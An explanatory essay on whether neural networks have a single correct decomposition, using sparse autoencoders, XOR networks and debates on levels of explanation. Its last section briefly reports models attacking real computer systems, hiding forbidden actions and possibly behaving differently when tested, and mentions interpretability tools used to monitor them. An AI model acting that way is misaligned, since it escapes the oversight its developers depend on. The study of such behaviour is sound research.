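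Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It divided the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

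This is good evidence that the features of a large dictionary can be divided into parts. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the network may not assemble a direction from the parts researchers divide it into. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task, but they have no rule for choosing one. They studied only two language models and did not test the largest dictionaries that others have trained.

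### Whether stricter tests would leave one explanation

One response to these results is that each network does have a single correct decomposition, but current tests are too weak to find it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to account for all the network's states and to show that anything their explanation leaves out makes no difference.

This requirement settles the conflict in the three-unit network. On the input (0, 0), raising only unit 2 from 0 to 2 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if unit 1 alone carried P. The claim that unit 2 alone carries P fails in the same way. The claim that units 1 and 2 carry P together passes, because it leaves out no units and still scores 16 out of 16. The adversarial test for parameter components is similarly strict, since it also checks whether the components that an explanation leaves out make no difference.

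Neuroscientists have used combined interventions for the same purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a brain area that is active in both hemispheres while a mouse prepares to move. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The comparison showed that the two sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other.

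But even strict tests can leave several explanations. The three-unit network also fits an algorithm that adds A and B and outputs 1 if the total is 1. All three units together carry the total, so this explanation leaves nothing out. Replacing all three activations produces the source's output, as the algorithm predicts. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for sparsity could not narrow the explanations to one, and they doubt that an extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

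One can also defend a single decomposition by arguing that the network's own neurons are the right units. Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata trained image models of very different sizes. In small models a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in large ones different neurons covered specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that a trained network already has a fixed set of neurons, whereas a researcher can choose the size of a dictionary.

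*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with experiments on a large language model. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell texts that activated it from random texts with 95% accuracy.

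These results strengthen the case that neurons are useful parts, but they do not show that other divisions are wrong. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single job depends on what counts as one job. The XOR study also weakens the argument that neurons provide a unique explanation. Almost all the explanations it counted assigned gates to individual units, so choosing those units as the parts did not determine what each one computes.

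### Explanations at different levels

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume there is one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study mechanisms within mechanisms. A neuron's firing may be a single step in an explanation of behaviour, but it is itself explained by ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. On this view, the broad base64 feature and the three narrower ones could all be correct, just as an animal can be both a bird and a sparrow.

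Networks also have properties that do not belong to any particular part. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts a "learning mechanics" that describes training and performance mainly through aggregate statistics. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, and compares the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology. A law relating a network's performance to its size, for example, would be compatible with an account of how the network computes XOR.

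Differences of level explain some of the disagreement about the three-unit network. The sum of A and B determines P and Q (if the sum is 0, P is 0 and Q is 1), so someone can accept both the explanation in terms of P and Q and the one in terms of the sum. But the claims that unit 1 alone carries P and that unit 2 alone carries P are at the same level and imply opposite predictions about changing unit 2, so they cannot both be correct. Méloux and colleagues tried to count only conflicts of this sort by holding the aim and the type of simplification fixed. Some of the explanations they counted are still compatible, such as the formulas that differ only in notation.

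If several levels are acceptable, researchers must also choose which one to study. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to faces would then test whether the wider population of neurons can distinguish faces without it.

They also recommend looking for what stays the same when other things change. Separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that together span nearly the same space of directions. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two pairs have no direction in common, but either pair can describe every point in the same plane. The plane is therefore a better candidate for a stable part of the network than any of the four directions.

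The same approach could help with XOR. If networks with different starting weights all used the steps P and Q but carried them out in different units, they would be a case of multiple realisation, and the algorithm would be the stable part of the explanation. However, in Méloux and colleagues' standard set-up, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted each network. Comparing networks would settle the choice of algorithm only if one kept recurring and the others did not.

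### Judging explanations by prediction and intervention

Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts, rather than by whether it mirrors the network's one real structure. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar response, that several explanations are acceptable if each serves its purpose.

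In the three-unit network, how useful a claim about P's location is depends on the question. An engineer who wants the output to be 1 on the input (0, 0) can raise either unit 1 or unit 2, so both claims about where P is located are useful. Suppose instead that a fault sets unit 1 to 0 on the input (0, 1). The total is then 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and the output is 0. Someone who believed that unit 2 alone carried P would wrongly expect the output to stay at 1.

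The explanation that assigns P to both units makes no prediction about this fault, because it gives a meaning to the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2) but not to (0, 2). Predicting the fault's effect requires the activations themselves and the rule for adding them up. The explanation in terms of P and Q is enough for questions about which inputs produce an output of 1, and it is easier to use.

This standard is close to Buckner's counterfactual power, and it handles most of the XOR results well. Explanations that differ only in notation tie, because they give the same answers to every question. Explanations at different levels can each be best for some questions. Explanations that give false answers lose to those that don't, as long as someone asks the relevant questions. A researcher who asked only about normal inputs would never discover the difference between the four output gates, and could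 be as parochial as Buckner feared functionalists would be. Williams and colleagues' requirement that a decomposition work in different research contexts partly guards against this.

The standard also needs to specify what counts as a good prediction. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate in which critics of one method warned that its interventions might activate "dormant pathways", which the network doesn't normally use. Defenders replied that the method's explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the network. Both could be right. An intervention on a dormant pathway can reliably change the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but it doesn't show how the network normally produces that output.

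Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change also disturbs other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect does not reveal what the region contributes. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state what operation a component is thought to perform, then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. An explanation that passes such tests has much better support than one that predicts only that removing a part will do harm.

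The XOR evidence all comes from tiny networks, and fewer rival explanations may fit a language model that performs many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but say that anyone who expects this must show why.

### From complete explanation to nearer uses

Some of the largest research teams are now putting less effort into complete decompositions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic. The team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

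Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly.

Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Newer models can solve harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey also reports that it has been difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and easier to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these kinds of tools to monitor its models, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

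The statement is good evidence of which research the team now considers most useful. An investigator may only need to know whether a model would have acted differently if it had not believed it was being tested. A partial explanation can answer that question correctly, whether or not it belongs to a unique decomposition of the whole network.

It is much weaker evidence about whether such a decomposition exists. A complete explanation may be possible but too slow or expensive to find while models are changing quickly. Even a complete description of a network might not settle the question. Méloux and colleagues could inspect every weight and run every subnetwork of their main XOR network, but they still found many explanations that met the field's usual standards.
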